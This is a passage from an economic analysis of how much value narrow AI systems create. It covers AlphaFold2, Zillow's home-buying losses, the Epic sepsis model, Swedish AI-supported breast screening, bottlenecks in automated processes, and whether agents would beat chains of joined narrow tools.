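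### Multiplying structures by the cost of an experiment

At $100,000 per experiment, 200 million predicted structures would be worth $20 trillion. Hassabis and colleagues similarly estimate that solving the structures by experiment would have taken hundreds of millions of years.

RCSB PDB's *Impact* uses the same multiplication for its archive of more than 200,000 experimental structures and gets $20 billion. This is a reasonable estimate of what it would cost to replace the archive, but it doesn't measure what the archive is worth. The method works much worse for predictions, because nobody was ever going to pay for 200 million experiments.

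Suppose AlphaFold2 predicts the structures of three proteins. The first is a promising drug target, and a laboratory would have spent $100,000 to determine its structure. A biologist would pay $5,000 for the structure of the second, but not $100,000. The third comes from a microbe that no one studies.

| Protein | Value by multiplication | Value if the prediction replaces the experiment | Value if the prediction only speeds up the experiment |
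|---|---|---|---|
| Drug target | $100,000 | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Biologist's protein | $100,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Obscure microbe's protein | $100,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Total | $300,000 | $105,000 | $15,000 |

The last column assumes that the laboratory still does its experiment but saves $10,000 by using the prediction as a template. Hill and Stein's results suggest that this column is closer to what has happened so far, since experimenters are solving as many structures as before. Most of the 200 million proteins are probably like the microbe's. Even in SwissProt, which favours important proteins, only 14% of entries had a linked paper between 2017 and 2024, excluding papers about their structure.

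Valuing a predicted structure at the cost of the experiment it replaced can also greatly underestimate its worth, for example if the structure leads to a drug that saves thousands of lives.

### Asking the users

Surveying users is another way to value a free tool. The AlphaFold predictions are in a database hosted by EMBL-EBI, a European bioinformatics institute near Cambridge. *Open data* (2026), a Frontier Economics report commissioned by EMBL-EBI, estimates that the institute's resources save their users time worth £11.8 billion a year. That figure covers all of EMBL-EBI's roughly 30 data resources, so it does not measure the value of AlphaFold2 alone. Only 8% of the people surveyed named the AlphaFold database as the one they used most.

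The £11.8 billion is also generous. Users said that the resources saved them 11 hours a week on average, and Frontier Economics multiplied this by the value of their time and an estimated 520,000 users. But of those who explained their answers, 27% said they couldn't estimate the saving or otherwise didn't answer, and another 11% had guessed. Leaving out these groups didn't materially change the result, but the remaining answers may still be inaccurate.

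Survey respondents said they would pay an average of £3,352 a year for access, or £1.7 billion in total, which is about a seventh of the value of the time saved. The payment figure is probably too low, since many people answered according to their budgets rather than how useful they found the database.

Giving AlphaFold 8% of each total would make its database worth between about £140 million and £940 million a year, which is a more believable starting point than $20 trillion. This estimate is very rough, because the resource someone uses most often isn't necessarily the one they value most. It also leaves out people who run AlphaFold2 themselves or get its predictions from another website, and any benefit to future patients.

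Some of that value comes from the database, not the AI system alone. Without the database, biologists would need the skill and computing power to run the code themselves. Frontier Economics found that papers mentioning the database covered a wider range of topics than papers that cited only the algorithm, although this doesn't prove the database caused the difference.

### The wait for medicines

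The largest benefits of AlphaFold2 may come from new drugs, but it is too early to see them. Researchers first have to establish that a protein contributes to a disease, then find a molecule that binds to the protein, improve the molecule, test it in animals and run clinical trials. This usually takes 10 to 15 years, so a project that began with a prediction in July 2021 would normally produce an approved drug between 2031 and 2036.

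Even in an unusually fast case, getting from a protein's structure to an approved drug took six years. In 1989 researchers published the structure of a protein that HIV needs to reproduce. Chemists used its shape to design molecules that would block it, and in 1995 American regulators approved saquinavir, the first drug of this kind. The AIDS epidemic had led regulators to speed up their reviews, and researchers already knew that the virus couldn't spread without the protein. They don't yet have that kind of knowledge about many of the proteins whose structures AlphaFold2 has predicted.

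Some early signs of AlphaFold2's value are encouraging but hard to interpret. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that papers linked to AlphaFold2 were about twice as likely as other structural biology papers to be cited in clinical articles. But researchers and laboratories that adopted AlphaFold2 showed no significant increase in clinical citations. Citations of their work in patents rose by 23% for researchers and 34% for laboratories, but users of other new methods saw similar gains.

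The delay also reduces what a company would pay for such a tool. If a firm wants a 10% annual return, $1 billion of profit in 13 years is worth about $290 million today, and less after accounting for the high chance that the drug will fail.

### Who gets the money

Google DeepMind earns nothing directly when a university biologist downloads a structure. As with weather forecasts, the public benefit is a poor guide to the commercial incentive to build more such systems. A Nobel Prize and a good reputation among scientists are worth something to the company, but no one has published an estimate of how much.

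The commercial plan depends on drugs. In 2021 Hassabis founded Isomorphic Labs, a drug design company under Google's parent Alphabet, to build on the breakthrough. Isomorphic Labs helped develop AlphaFold3, which also predicts how proteins interact with DNA and drug molecules. Non-commercial researchers can use it for free through a Google DeepMind website. A drug company makes money only when a medicine gets through every stage of development, and a predicted structure helps mainly with the early stages. Isomorphic Labs therefore has a reason to want AI that can do more of the process, although AlphaFold2's record doesn't show whether that would take agents or just more narrow systems.

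## Narrow systems that disappointed, and what separates them from the successes

AlphaFold2 is famous because it worked, and most of the other narrow systems whose value researchers have studied also worked, so the record is a biased sample. Suppose 100 companies each build a narrow system. Twenty gain $10 million each and the other 80 lose $1 million each, so the average gain is $1.2 million. If all 20 winners publish their results but only four of the losers do, the average published gain is about $8.2 million.

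Companies have little reason to publicize their failures, and outsiders often can't check sellers' claims. Physician's Weekly quotes researchers who tested one hospital model and complained of "confidential, non-peer-reviewed model performance documents" for products of this kind. Without a count of failures, nobody can say how often narrow systems disappoint, but a few well-documented cases help explain why some do.

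### Zillow's home-buying programme

Zillow is an American property website known for its automated estimates of home values. Through a programme called Zillow Offers, it also bought, renovated and resold homes. The programme depended on predicting what each home would sell for a few months later, and Zillow bought homes with its own money based on these predictions.

In November 2021, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close the programme and cut about a quarter of its staff. It wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them that summer than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million the next quarter. Rich Barton, the chief executive, said "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated".

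Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public. The $304 million comes to about $31,000 per home bought. National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021) reports that the company planned to sell its remaining 7,000 homes for $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each, so the error was roughly 8% of the price. An error of that size can easily wipe out a reseller's margin, though it does little harm on a web page that gives owners a rough estimate of their home's value.

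A price model can be right on average and still lose a company money, because sellers choose which offers to accept. Suppose a model overvalues half of all homes by $20,000 and undervalues the other half by $20,000. If 60% of owners accept the offers that are too high and only 20% accept the ones that are too low, three-quarters of the homes the company buys will be ones the model overvalued, and the company will overpay by $10,000 on average. This probably contributed to Zillow's losses, although the company didn't mention it in its announcement.

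Bad forecasts were only part of Zillow's problem. Its sales fell short of its own target mainly because it couldn't renovate and resell homes fast enough. Even without the $304 million write-down, its homes business would have lost about $118 million that quarter, and the business had also lost money in 2020.

There was little sign of this in the sales figures. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* reports that the programme's revenue had grown by 531% in a year, to $1.17 billion. But revenue includes the full sale price of each home, so a house bought for $400,000 and sold for $380,000 adds $380,000 to revenue despite the loss.

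Some of Zillow's loss went to the people who sold it their homes at high prices. Its website and advertising business made $130 million before tax in the same quarter. That business can publish an inaccurate estimate of a home's value without having to buy the home.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a condition in which the body's extreme reaction to an infection damages its own organs, and patients are more likely to survive if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a model that recalculates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. A high score triggers an alert, and a doctor or nurse decides how to respond. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model.

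Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. This is the same measure used for the credit scores, and random ranking gets 0.5. University of Michigan researchers found an AUC of only 0.63 when they tested the model on nearly 40,000 stays at their own hospital (*Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*).

The gap came largely from different definitions of sepsis. Epic had trained the model on cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and dated the start of each case to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians had noticed, at about the time they noticed it. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and ignored scores from after treatment began. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study.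 Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, agreed that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but thought its definition was of little use to hospitals or patients.

The Michigan results also show how little the alerts added to what staff already knew:

| Group | Hospital stays |
|---|---|
| All | 38,455 |
| Patient had sepsis | 2,552 |
| Model raised an alert | 6,971 |
| Model raised an alert and patient had sepsis | 843 |
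| Same, but staff had not given antibiotics in time | 183 |

Only 12% of the patients the model flagged had sepsis, or 843 people. The alerts could have improved treatment for at most 183 of them, because staff treated the others in time anyway. A hospital would have to check about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment it could have improved. The model also missed two-thirds of all sepsis cases.

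Alerts take up time even when they are correct. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the University of Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 patient arrived, because nurses said there were too many.

Epic released a better version in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on about 227,000 hospital visits in four health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case that began within the next 12 hours. The study did not measure whether the model saved lives. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still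 using the old version in August 2025, so wide adoption is poor evidence that a system works.

Even a weak model can help if the right person responds to it. *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial of 598 emergency patients in Cleveland. For half of them, a sepsis model flagged the patient's record and the hospital also notified a pharmacist. Those patients got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others, and spent more days alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks. Tarabichi said in an announcement by MetroHealth, which runs the hospital, that recent studies had tested "how that score worked in isolation", which suggests that the trial used Epic's model. The trial tested the flag and the pharmacist together, so the pharmacist may account for most of the benefit.

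A more accurate model doesn't necessarily save more time. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a review of trials, describes a Thai hospital whose model had an AUC of 0.93. Its alerts cut the median time to antibiotics only from 50 minutes to 46, because the hospital was already giving them quickly.

### Breast-cancer screening in Sweden

In Swedish breast-cancer screening, two radiologists normally read each woman's mammograms. In the MASAI trial, an AI system gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. The system also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists still decided which women to call back for more tests.

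Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results for about 106,000 women, whom the researchers randomly assigned to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. The number of cancers found comes from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, and the reduction in reading from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*:

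| Outcome | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Radiologists' reading work | 44% less | – |

Interval cancers are diagnosed between screening rounds, and some of them were missed at the previous screening. The 12% difference in interval cancers is too uncertain to count as a reduction, since the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial was designed to rule out a rise of more than 20%, and it narrowly did. Lund University announced fewer missed cancers in its headline, which the evidence does not establish.

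The extra cancers found are also hard to interpret. AI-supported screening found 1.4 more per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, or 0.6 at the most favourable end of the range. So most of the extra cancers probably wouldn't have caused symptoms within two years. Finding some of them early may save lives, but others might never have caused harm, and women with those cancers would be treated unnecessarily. The expert panel thinks the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is encouraging, but showing that fewer women die would take longer follow-up.

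The saving in work is much clearer. Double reading takes 200 readings for every 100 women, and a 44% cut reduces this to 112. Health services can use the time because radiologists are scarce. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, describes radiologists reading hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer.

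The screening system therefore reduced the workload of busy staff, whereas Epic's alerts added to it. It was also easy to adopt. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, said a clinic basically just has to connect the software to its existing computer systems, and many Swedish regions have begun to do so. England is gathering more evidence first. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that a £10 million trial there will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years.

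### Successes and failures side by side

| System | Output | Time until the outcome is known | Cost of an error | Who acts on it | Who gains | Best evidence of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and ads | Chance of a click or purchase | Seconds to days | Tiny | Website, automatically | Platforms, sellers, some users | Randomised trials |
| Card fraud | Chance of fraud | Days to months | Usually small | Bank, automatically | Banks and customers | Industry figures |
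| Car loans | Chance of default | Years | Thousands of dollars | Lender, automatically | Lender, some borrowers | Random assignment |
| eBay translation | Translated search or title | Days, through sales | Small | Shoppers | Buyers and sellers | Natural experiment |
| Weather | Future weather | Hours to weeks | Small to disastrous | Forecasters, farmers, the public | Mostly the public | Accuracy tests, trial of an older forecast |
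| AlphaFold2 | Protein shape | Months or years, if ever | A wasted experiment | Biologists | Researchers, perhaps patients | Natural experiment |
| Zillow Offers | Resale price | Months | Tens of thousands of dollars | Zillow | Some home sellers | Company accounts |
| Epic sepsis model | Risk of sepsis | Hours to days | A wasted check or a death | Doctors and nurses | Unclear | Outside tests, one small trial |
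| Breast screening | Risk of cancer | Weeks to two years | A needless recall or a missed cancer | Radiologists | Health services, probably patients | Randomised trial |

The successful systems tend to have one well-defined output, plentiful past outcomes to learn from, many repetitions, and an organisation already set up to act. But none of these conditions guarantees success, and some systems have succeeded despite lacking one.

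A well-defined output lets developers check whether a model was right, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for success. Epic's model suffered because hospitals, billing offices and researchers disagree about what counts as sepsis. Zillow lost money even though a resale price in dollars is very well defined. A sentence has many acceptable translations, but eBay's translation system still increased trade because shoppers only needed to recognise the product.

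Past outcomes are useful if the future resembles them or if the model can learn from something closely related. Google DeepMind's hurricane model learned from fewer than 5,000 past storms, but also from decades of global weather data. Zillow presumably had records of far more than 5,000 home sales, but those records didn't prepare the company for the unusual housing market of 2021, when prices had risen very quickly during the pandemic.

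Using a system many times turns a small improvement per use into a large total gain and lets independent errors cancel out. Suppose a company's price estimates are typically off by $30,000 per home, and the errors are independent. Over 10,000 homes, the average error is typically only $300 (30,000 ÷ √10,000). But if the whole market turns out 8% weaker than the model predicted, every estimate is wrong in the same direction, and buying more homes increases the loss. A forecast can also be valuable with few repetitions if the stakes are high. Only a few hurricanes hit the United States in a typical year, but each can do billions of dollars of damage.

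A bank can refuse a suspicious payment within a second because its payment system already approves or refuses each payment. Hospital staff could act on sepsis alerts but had little time to spare. Zillow couldn't renovate homes as fast as it bought them. AlphaFold2 succeeded even though no organisation was waiting for 200 million protein structures. Individual biologists could use them because the database was free and easy to search.

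The damage from a system's errors also matters, but mainly compared with what would happen without the system. Someone has to forecast hurricanes, approve card payments and read mammograms, so a model that makes fewer mistakes than the old method is an improvement even if its mistakes do serious damage. Zillow didn't have to buy any homes, so its model needed to be accurate enough to make a new and risky business profitable, which is much harder than being more accurate than an existing method.

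### How much work is suitable

*What Can Machines Learn and What Does It Mean for Occupations* (Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock, 2018) estimated which work is suitable for machine learning. It used a US government database that breaks 964 occupations into about 18,000 tasks, which share 2,069 more general work activities. Online workers rated each activity against 23 statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One criterion was whether the inputs and outputs can be measured well enough for a machine to learn the link between them. The study came out before large language models were widely used, so the ratings mostly concern the kinds of prediction that narrow systems make.

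The study scores each task, so the share that counts as suitable depends heavily on the cutoff. The average score was 3.47, with a standard deviation of 0.31, and the scores roughly follow a bell curve. Only about 4% of tasks qualify at a cutoff of 4, while almost half qualify at 3.5.

The individual scores also raise some doubts. The five highest-scoring occupations include credit authorisers, as one would expect, but also concierges and undertakers. A more reliable finding is that most occupations include some suitable tasks, while few if any consist entirely of them. The ratings also cover only technical feasibility, not the cost of errors or whether an organisation is ready to act.

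Estimates for particular kinds of system are lower than the roughly 50% at the top of that range. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) identifies just over 420 tasks in the same database that computer vision could help with, or about 2% of the total. Many of those tasks also include work unrelated to images.

In *Global Automation Atlas*, Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026) used a language model to judge which of 18,797 tasks existing technology could feasibly automate, at least in part, in each of 124 economies. The share ranged from 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China. In high-income countries, fixed rules could handle about a quarter of the automatable tasks, and physical machines such as robots another quarter. The remaining half includes scoring and inference, the typical work of a narrow system, as well as planning and information processing. Scoring and inference therefore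 probably account for well under a third of all tasks, even where the automatable share is highest. Planning is a separate category in the study and is more prominent in richer countries.

All these estimates start from work that people already do, so they miss much of what narrow systems are good for. For example, they leave out choosing a different homepage for each Netflix member, which was never anyone's job.

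## The cost of joining narrow tools together

Even an accurate count of the tasks that suit machine learning wouldn't show how much time a business could save, because in most processes one task feeds the next. A company can have an excellent tool for most of the steps and still make the whole process only about twice as fast.

Suppose a process has ten steps that each take an hour, or 600 minutes in all. Narrow tools cut seven of the steps to one minute each, so the process takes 187 minutes and is 3.2 times as fast. But someone has to put the right files into each tool, check the output and pass it on. If this handoff takes 15 minutes per tool, the total rises to 292 minutes, and the process is only about twice as fast as it was without the tools.

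Faster tools would hardly help, since the seven automated steps already take only seven of the 292 minutes. If a share *s* of the work becomes instant and the rest takes as long as before, the process becomes 1 ÷ (1 − *s*) times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. With seven of the ten steps automated, *s* is 0.7, and the three remaining steps are bottlenecks that limit the speedup to a factor of 3.3, even without handoffs. Automating nine steps would raise the limit to 10.

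At one electric motor factory, for example, a worker used to solder cables, run a coating machine and inspect finished motors, one after another. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) reports that a soldering robot raised the throughput of this stage by 81 to 99%, but that the estimated gain for the whole process was only about 5%. The stage had taken about a tenth of the 53 minutes needed for each motor, so even cutting its time to zero would have raised the throughput of the whole process by only 11%. The 5% estimate assumes the factory makes one motor at a time. If many motors are in production at once, output depends on the slowest stage, so the true gain could be zero or much more than 5%.

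The work left over may also be harder than average. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), which studies the automation of reviews inside organisations, points out that a tool's success on routine cases doesn't show how much work the remaining cases take. For example, if a tool handles 90% of an insurer's claims but the other 10% already took up half of the staff's time, the speed-up is at most twofold, not tenfold. Hill and Stein suggest that bottlenecks may also help explain why AlphaFold2's free protein structures haven't yet produced a visible rise in early drug research.

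### When quality multiplies

One poorly done step can also reduce the value of the others. The economist Michael Kremer proposed a model of this in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In the model, the value of the output depends on the product of the quality of each step. If each of ten steps goes right 99% of the time, the whole process goes right about 90% of the time. At 95% per step, this falls to about 60%.

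The value of a better tool depends on the steps around it. In a ten-step process, raising one step's success rate from 80% to 100% adds 20 percentage points to the overall success rate if the other nine steps are perfect. If the other nine each work 90% of the time, it adds only about 8 points.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply this idea to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the others and do them better. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, a post on the aleximas newsletter, explains that in this model the quality of a task is proportional to the time spent on it, and output is the product of the qualities.

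Suppose a worker has eight hours for two tasks, the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and output is the product of the two qualities. Spending four hours on each task gives an output of 4 × 4 = 16. If a tool does the first task at a quality of 3, which is worse than the worker's 4, the worker can spend all eight hours on the second task, and output rises to 3 × 8 = 24. Any tool with a quality above 2 would raise output.

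This result favours narrow tools, because even a mediocre tool can be worth having if it frees people for the tasks that matter. However, the result depends on quality growing in proportion to time, and a report that took eight hours is rarely twice as good as one that took four.

The same model implies that automating one task changes the gain from automating the next. The newsletter post gives the example of a firm that can pay $10 million to automate one task in a job. The firm still needs the worker if 19 other tasks remain, but it can save the whole wage if this is the last task. So the more of a job narrow tools already do, the more a firm may pay for something that does the rest. This counts against the claim that good narrow tools weaken the incentive to build agents.

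The argument is weaker for large employers. A company with 20 people in the same job can halve the time the work takes and then employ ten, without fully automating anyone's work. The last task in a job may also need only another narrow system. The post argues that long-haul truck drivers are at more risk than management consultants because driving makes up most of their job, and a self-driving truck can do that even if it can do nothing else.

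### Chains of automated steps

A company can avoid some handoffs by feeding the output of one automated step straight into the next and having a person check only the final result. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) call this an AI chain. Their model assumes that AI has some chance of success at each step and that the worker runs the chain again if the final result is wrong.

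In one of their examples, a process has three steps (the times could be in minutes):

| Step | Time by hand | Time to instruct AI and check its work once | AI's chance of success | Average time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

The average time a step takes with AI is the time for one attempt divided by the chance of success. If each step is considered separately, the first two are quicker by hand and the third is quicker with AI, for a total of 35.4 minutes. But if AI does all three, the worker only has to check the third. The chain succeeds about 26% of the time (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), so it takes 3.9 attempts on average, or 15.6 minutes at four minutes each. The company should therefore give AI the second step, even though AI fails at it 70% of the time.

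This works only if the final check catches every mistake, however many steps came before it, and failed attempts do no harm. The first condition is doubtful in many jobs. Demirer and colleagues describe a data scientist who lets AI find the data, analyse them and draft a report, and then checks only the report. They assume that this check takes the same effort whether or not AI also did the analysis. But someone who didn't do the analysis may have to redo part of the work to find an error in the report. In the three-step example, each attempt takes four minutes to instruct and check. If it took more than about nine, the chain would no longer be worthwhile.

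The order of the steps matters too. Another of the paper's examples has two steps that suit AI fairly well and two that don't. The process takes 24.2 minutes if the suitable steps are next to each other, because the company can chain them. It takes 28 minutes if they alternate with the unsuitable ones, because the company then does best to use no AI at all. A prediction based only on the number of suitable steps would give the same gain in both cases.

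Demirer and colleagues find signs of this in data on how people use Anthropic's AI models. People tend to give AI consecutive steps, and among similar steps, those next to other AI-performed steps are more likely to go to AI. In processes where the steps suited to AI are scattered, AI does a smaller share of the work. The researchers used a language model to work out the order of steps for most occupations, but they found similar patterns in business processes whose steps practitioners had ordered. The data cover where people use AI, not how much time or money they save.

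Chaining can also make gains arrive suddenly. In a two-step version of the example, the company uses no AI until a measure of the AI's quality reaches 0.5, and then uses it for only one step until about 0.92. Above that, the company chains both steps, and each further improvement is worth more than before. Gains measured just below such a threshold are a poor guide to gains just above it, whether an agent or narrow tools perform the steps.

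### Decisions that have to match

A tool can do its own job well but make someone else's harder. *AI Adoption and System-Wide Change* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2021) describes a shop that decides what to recommend and what to stock. Without AI, the shop always recommends its most popular product, so its stock managers know what to order. An AI recommender makes better choices, but its recommendations vary over time, so the stock may no longer match them.

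How much this matters depends on how closely the two decisions are linked. An Amazon customer may buy a product that is in stock even if it isn't the best match. Stitch Fix chooses clothes and posts them to its customers, so it gains nothing from having an item in stock if the customer sends it back.

As a numerical example, suppose the popular product is the right recommendation 60% of the time. In the loosely linked shop, a right recommendation is worth $5 and matching stock is worth $3, and the shop can earn either without the other. The tightly linked shop earns $10 if it gets both right and nothing otherwise.

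| | Loosely linked | Tightly linked |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | $6.00 | $6.00 |
| AI recommender only | $6.80 | $6.00 |
| AI recommender that also informs the stock managers | $8.00 | $10.00 |

The recommender alone adds 80 cents in the loosely linked shop and nothing in the tightly linked one. Once the stock managers know what it will recommend, the tightly linked shop gains the most, as long as telling them costs less than it adds. The difference between the shops helps explain why some narrow systems paid off quickly. Better translation of eBay's listings, for instance, needed few changes elsewhere in the business.

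AI becomes valuable in the tightly linked shop when two parts of the company can pass a message between them. Agrawal and colleagues point out that an AI prediction is easier to pass on than a person's judgement. The shop can therefore solve its problem with an ordinary data connection and doesn't need an agent.

Such changes can still take a long time. AEI's *To understand AI adoption focus on the interdependencies* describes how AT&T was slow to replace its switchboard operators with machines that connected calls automatically. Connecting calls is a narrow task, but nearly every other part of the business depended on how the operators did it.

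### What adoption cost American manufacturers

Reorganising work takes time and money before it produces anything. A factory with 100 workers might make 1,000 parts a day. If it takes ten of them off production to redesign the line around a new AI system, output might fall to 900. A year later, all 100 might be back on production and making 1,150 parts. Measured productivity would first fall from 10 parts per worker to 9, then rise to 11.5. Economists call this dip and recovery the productivity J-curve. In 2021, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found evidence of it among listed US companies that invested in software and research. Part of the dip can be a measurement error, because statistics include the ten workers' wages but not the value of their redesign.

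*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same pattern in manufacturing, using two US Census Bureau datasets. One is a 2021 survey that asked factories about their use of AI in jobs such as quality control, equipment maintenance and sales forecasting. The other follows about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017. Both predate ChatGPT, so the AI they cover is mostly narrow.

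The study measures productivity as output relative to all inputs, including labour, equipment and materials. Its estimates are for an increase of one standard deviation in AI use:

| Comparison | Difference in productivity |
|---|---|
| Factories with more or less AI in 2021 | −1.33% |
| The same firms in 2012 and 2017 | About −2% |
| Factories whose use of AI depended on having the expertise | About −44% |

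The first estimate depends heavily on what the researchers adjust for. Without most of the adjustments, factories with more AI had higher output. The difference became clearly negative only after the researchers accounted for how much equipment each factory had. That adjustment is reasonable because factories with a lot of machinery also tend to use more AI. The second estimate compares each firm with itself, so lasting differences between firms can't explain it.

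The 44% estimate uses an instrument, as the study of Google Translate did. The instrument is whether a factory's manager named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier to using AI. The estimate applies only to the roughly 3% of factories in the sample that would have used less AI without the expertise. These factories kept fewer digital records than average, so they may have been especially unprepared. The instrument might also pick out overconfident managers, who could harm productivity in other ways. McElheran and colleagues offer some evidence against this kind of problem, since managers' answers didn't predict productivity in two groups of factories where they didn't predict AI use. Even so, 44% is far too uncertain to treat as typical.

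An earlier version of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* described its findings as causal evidence, but the December 2025 version says that its instrument is not meant to give definitive causal estimates.

The other results suggest where the costs came from. Using the same instrument, McElheran and colleagues found that factories with more AI held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff. Factories at least 25 years old also gave up management practices that had worked well, such as telling workers about production targets and reviewing performance figures with them. The researchers estimate that abandoning these practices explains about half of the productivity loss at older factories. AI seems to have disrupted how people there coordinated their work.

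Firms that were using AI in 2017 grew faster over the next four years. One standard deviation more AI use was associated with 0.8% more growth in employment, while manufacturing employment as a whole fell by 1.5%. Among younger factories, it was associated with about 2% more growth in output per worker. But these figures leave out firms that closed before 2021, some of which may have closed because their investment in AI failed. The data also don't show how long the gains took to make up for the early losses.

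Many factories avoided these costs by not using AI. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 22.8% of factories used any AI in 2021. In the survey, about 43% of managers named cost as a barrier and 28% had trouble finding a use for AI, while about 1% mentioned uncertainty about regulations or standards.

### Would agents avoid these costs?

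One agent could carry out a whole process without handoffs, but that doesn't mean agents would be worth much more than narrow tools. An agent wouldn't have avoided most of what happened in the factories, because a company that changes its production line still has to buy machines, retrain people and find new ways to share information, whatever kind of AI it uses.

Agents could do more about handoffs between pieces of software. In the ten-step process, let an agent do the seven automated steps in a row. Each step takes a minute, and a person spends 30 minutes checking the final result. If the result is wrong, the agent starts again. Using the formula for chains, the average length of the whole process is:

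| How the seven automated steps run | Total minutes |
|---|---|
| Separate tools with 15-minute handoffs | 292 |
| One chain, each step 99% reliable | 220 |
| One chain, each step 95% reliable | 233 |
| One chain, each step 80% reliable | 356 |
| One chain, each step 99% reliable, with a second 30-minute check after the third step | 249 |

The chain is faster than the separate tools as long as each step works at least 85% of the time. The last row matters when a mistake is hard to undo. If the fourth step pays a supplier, the company can't fix a mistake by running the chain again, so it will probably want a person to check before the money goes out. An agent that handles the whole process also needs permission to use every system, including the one that makes payments. The company can give each separate tool access only to what it needs.

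These times would be the same for seven narrow tools joined by software, provided they were as fast and reliable as the agent, but the work of setting them up would differ. A chain with 99% reliable steps saves 72 minutes per use compared with separate tools. If engineers need 300 hours to connect the tools, the company gets that time back after 250 uses. If an agent needs only 30 hours of setup, mostly to arrange permissions and tests, the company gets the time back after 25 uses. The agent would therefore be much better for a process that a company runs once a week, but the difference would hardly matter to a bank that scores millions of payments.

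Common interfaces, standard ways for programs to exchange data and prove that they have permission, reduce this advantage. They make it easier for an agent to use a tool, but also to connect two tools directly. If they cut the engineers' work from 300 hours to 60, the joined tools pay off after 50 uses. The agent may still cope better with unexpected inputs. When a supplier sends an invoice in an unfamiliar format, a fixed connection may fail, while an agent can try to interpret it. The agent can also misread the invoice without anyone noticing, which makes the final check harder.

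The 300, 60 and 30 hours are illustrations, and the real numbers will vary a lot between companies. McElheran and colleagues' data end before companies could buy general-purpose agents, and Demirer and colleagues didn't measure the cost of integration. A good test would automate the same process once with an agent and once with joined tools, then compare the total hours, including set-up, checking and repairs. It should also keep the amount of work the same, because *The Last Human Gate* notes that an organisation may use the time it saves to take on more projects. Its staff would then work as many hours as before, even if the automation had succeeded.

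The three steps that people still do by hand could matter more than the handoffs. If an agent could also do one of those steps in a minute, with the same 99% reliability, it would save another 59 minutes each time, almost as much as the 72 minutes saved by removing all seven handoffs. It would also raise the limit on the speed-up from 3.3 to 5. The case for agents therefore depends heavily on whether they can do work that no narrow tool does.

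## Estimates for predictive machine learning and generative AI

Economists and consultancies have also estimated AI's value to whole economies, usually separating predictive machine learning from generative AI. Predictive models are trained to output a score, class, ranking or forecast, and include fraud models and recommenders. Generative AI produces content such as text and code, and includes the general models behind most agents. The best-known estimates attribute far more value to the older, mostly predictive techniques, which seems to support the objection from narrow systems. But these are estimates of potential value, and companies' actual revenue from generative AI has grown very fast since they were made.

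### McKinsey's estimates of potential

*Notes from the AI frontier*, a 2018 report by the McKinsey Global Institute, examined more than 400 uses of AI in 19 industries. It estimated that deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, could create $3.5 trillion to $5.8 trillion of value a year. All analytical techniques together, including ordinary statistics, could create $9.5 trillion to $15.4 trillion.

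This kind of estimate is roughly the sum of each use's effect on sales or costs across a whole industry. For example, the institute found that personalised promotions could raise sales at physical shops by 1 to 2%. If those shops sold $10 trillion of goods a year, this use would add $100 billion to $200 billion to annual sales.

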